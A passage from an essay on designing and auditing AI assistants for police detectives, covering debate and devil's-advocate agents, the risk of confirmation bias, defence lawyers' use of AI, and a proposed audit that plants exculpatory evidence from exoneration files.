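Another design has two AI agents defend opposite answers while a person judges between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after two copies of GPT-4o debated a factual claim. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

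*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern. The study used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, while a single adviser brought no improvement. When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. For now, a police assistant should show the arguments to the detective instead of asking another model to pick the winner.

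A devil's advocate takes less computing, because only one agent argues, and it always argues against the user. Rahman and colleagues' figures for a single adviser suggest this is risky. The adviser brought 75% of people who started out wrong to the right answer when it argued for the truth, but 51% of those who started out right abandoned the right answer when it argued for a falsehood.

Suppose the same happened to 100 detectives, 80 of whom had the right suspect. The devil's advocate would correct 15 of the 20 who were wrong and mislead 41 of the 80 who were right. The harm should be smaller in practice, because a detective is unlikely to drop a suspect after one conversation and can check claims against the file. Still, the assistant should present the best case against Hale alongside the best case for him, and it should have to cite passages for both.

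Early trials of AI devil's advocates have mostly recorded what users thought of them. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which groups considering another AI's recommendations found the devil's advocate a useful collaborator. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". That could matter to a constable who doubts an inspector's theory. Another junior member thought that if the outcome was the same, the group might as well save its energy and decide without the AI.

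### Objections to the design

A quota of two passages for and two against might create false balance by giving a vague sighting of someone else as much space as a confession on video. Yang's team aimed for a score of zero because their questions had no accepted answer, but whether a suspect set the warehouse fire has a correct answer. Urminsky similarly argues in Chicago Booth Review that broader results help only if the added information is as good as the rest. The assistant should therefore guarantee each side a place in the table without implying that the sides are equally strong. It can show how many passages it found and whether each is a record, a first-hand account or hearsay.

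A more practical worry is that the assistant could overload detectives. A table with four explanations has eight cells, and one with ten would have twenty. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* proposes, but does not test, that moderate challenge improves group decisions while too much tires people and puts them off using the tool. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who were only given a recommendation. A detective who wants a phone number shouldn't have to read a table of rival theories. The assistant could save the full procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as arresting or charging someone or closing a line of inquiry.

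Counterarguments can also be too weak. If the assistant's best point in Hale's favour is that "other people may also have disliked the company", the detective may feel she has tested her theory when she has only dismissed a weak objection. A separate agent that runs its own searches might criticise the case against Hale better than the model that has just written it. If the agent finds nothing substantial, it should report that.

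The assistant may invent some alternatives. A language model can always suggest that a business rival hired an arsonist, and a defence lawyer may later ask why police ignored the idea. An invented theory could also make an innocent person a suspect. The assistant could be required to cite at least one passage in the file before it names anyone. But this rule would miss a culprit about whom police have collected nothing, so "something else" stays in the table.

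Users who ignore the evidence an assistant shows them are the hardest to help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added a language model's analyses to another AI's recommendations on two tasks, including predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The analyses didn't significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the AI. One remedy is to require the detective to write a short reply to the strongest evidence against her theory before she can export a report. Miller reviews similar methods, called cognitive forcing, that make people think before they see an AI's recommendation. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance, but they didn't significantly improve performance, and users liked them least. A written reply would at least let a supervisor see how the detective had explained away the toll record.

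### What defence lawyers have done with AI

Innocence organisations search old files for evidence that police AI assistants may miss, so their work is a natural way to test the technology. Few results have been documented yet. Michael Semanchik, a lawyer who used CoCounsel at the California Innocence Project, told the ABA Journal that it helped him find inconsistencies in witness statements and testimony in several ongoing cases. He worked from a limited set of documents, and said the technology couldn't yet judge the strength of new evidence when a case first arrived.

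The Innocence Project's *The Gift of Time* credits tools from Relativity, which makes software for searching legal documents, with helping to free Ian Schweitzer in Hawaii in 2023. He had spent 23 years in prison for the 1991 murder of Dana Ireland. Police had interviewed hundreds of people over nine years, so there was a lot to search. But new DNA evidence was central to his release, and the article celebrates the company's support, so it isn't good evidence that AI found something human readers had missed.

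Other projects extract information on a larger scale. In *Innocence Discovery Lab*, Ibrahim, Dao and Shah used language models on documents collected by Innocence Project New Orleans and the National Registry of Exonerations. *Tech Note* (2024), a follow-up from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), explains that such documents can reveal what individual officers did in a case, but that their volume and lack of structure make them hard to use. A name either appears in a document or doesn't, so finding every officer's name is easier to check than finding evidence of innocence.

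### An audit with known answers

A buyer can't tell from a demonstration whether an assistant finds disconfirming evidence. She needs to test it on case files in which that evidence has already been identified, and exoneration files are the best source.

Sandra Hemme's case could provide such a file. According to the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the state withheld evidence about crimes that another man, Holman, had committed in the months before and after the murder for which she was convicted. Almost all the physical evidence had been destroyed, so her lawyers had to rely on investigation. An auditor could return the withheld documents to the file, ask the assistant about Hemme, and check whether it finds them.

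The audit would have six stages:

1. **Prepare the files.** Change names, places and dates consistently, because the model may have read about a famous exoneration in training. Then ask it about the case without the file, and drop the case if it recognises it.
2. **List the evidence.** Two lawyers separately list every item for and against the main suspect before anyone runs the assistant, and a third settles their disagreements.
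3. **Plant items.** Add exculpatory documents in several versions. One toll record might name Hale, for example, while another gives only his number plate. If the rest of the file stays the same, repeated runs will show how much the name matters.
4. **Ask opposite questions.** Use "Evidence that Hale set the fire", "Evidence that Hale did not set the fire" and "What caused the fire?" Add versions in which the user states a belief.
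5. **Repeat each question ten times in new sessions.** An auditor could also copy Adas and colleagues in pairing each belief with its negation and with questions that lean either way.
6. **Compare the passages and the answers.** Record what the search returned separately from what the answer included, since either step can lose the toll record.

The main measure is recall, the share of the disconfirming evidence that the assistant finds for each question. A good assistant would score well whichever way the question leaned. The difference between its scores on questions that lean opposite ways shows how much the wording matters, but it isn't enough by itself, because an assistant that found no disconfirming evidence for either question would have a difference of zero.

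The auditor can also measure how far two sets of results overlap:

overlap = passages in both sets / passages in either set

In the original arson example, the leading question and the open one each returned five notes. Two of the eight distinct notes appeared in both sets, an overlap of 25%. Some difference is reasonable because the questions aren't the same, but the detective should know that changing the wording replaced three of her five results.

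Recall of incriminating evidence matters just as much, because an assistant could otherwise pass by hiding everything against Hale, as the balanced selection nearly did. The audit also needs some files in which the main suspect is guilty beyond serious doubt. If it used only exoneration files, software that always favored innocence would score well.

A small audit could easily mislead. If an assistant finds half of 20 planted items, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. With 120 items, four in each of 30 files, the margin falls to about nine points. The true margins would be wider, because items in the same file aren't independent.

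### Who could run it

Police forces could run a basic version of the test on their own closed cases before signing a contract. They know the files and already have the legal right to hold them, but a force that likes a product has little reason to look hard for its faults. A university or a public testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be more independent, and could work with innocence organisations that can supply files and recognise exculpatory evidence.

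Conviction review units, which prosecutors' offices set up to re-examine old cases, are another possibility. They hold both the original file and whatever came to light later. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Could Help Wrongful Conviction Review Cases* reports that the Los Angeles unit had received 2,262 requests by January 2024. An audit could also help such a unit decide whether to trust an assistant with its backlog.

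Whoever runs the audit would need:

- the same product and settings that detectives use, with stored user profiles switched off or under the auditor's control;
- the list of passages returned for each question, with their ranks, as well as the final answer;
- the version of the model, and notice when the vendor changes it;
- legal permission to use the files, with protection for victims and witnesses;
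- the right to publish the results, including bad ones.

Vendors may refuse to reveal their assistants' search results, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The auditor could still ask opposite questions and count the items of evidence in the answers, but she couldn't tell whether a missing item was lost in the search or in the summary. Police forces have more leverage than researchers because they can make access a condition of purchase. A computer could finish the test runs in days, since thirty files, five questions and ten repeats come to 1,500 runs. The lawyers would need longer, because they would have to find the evidence in every file themselves before they could say what the assistant had missed.
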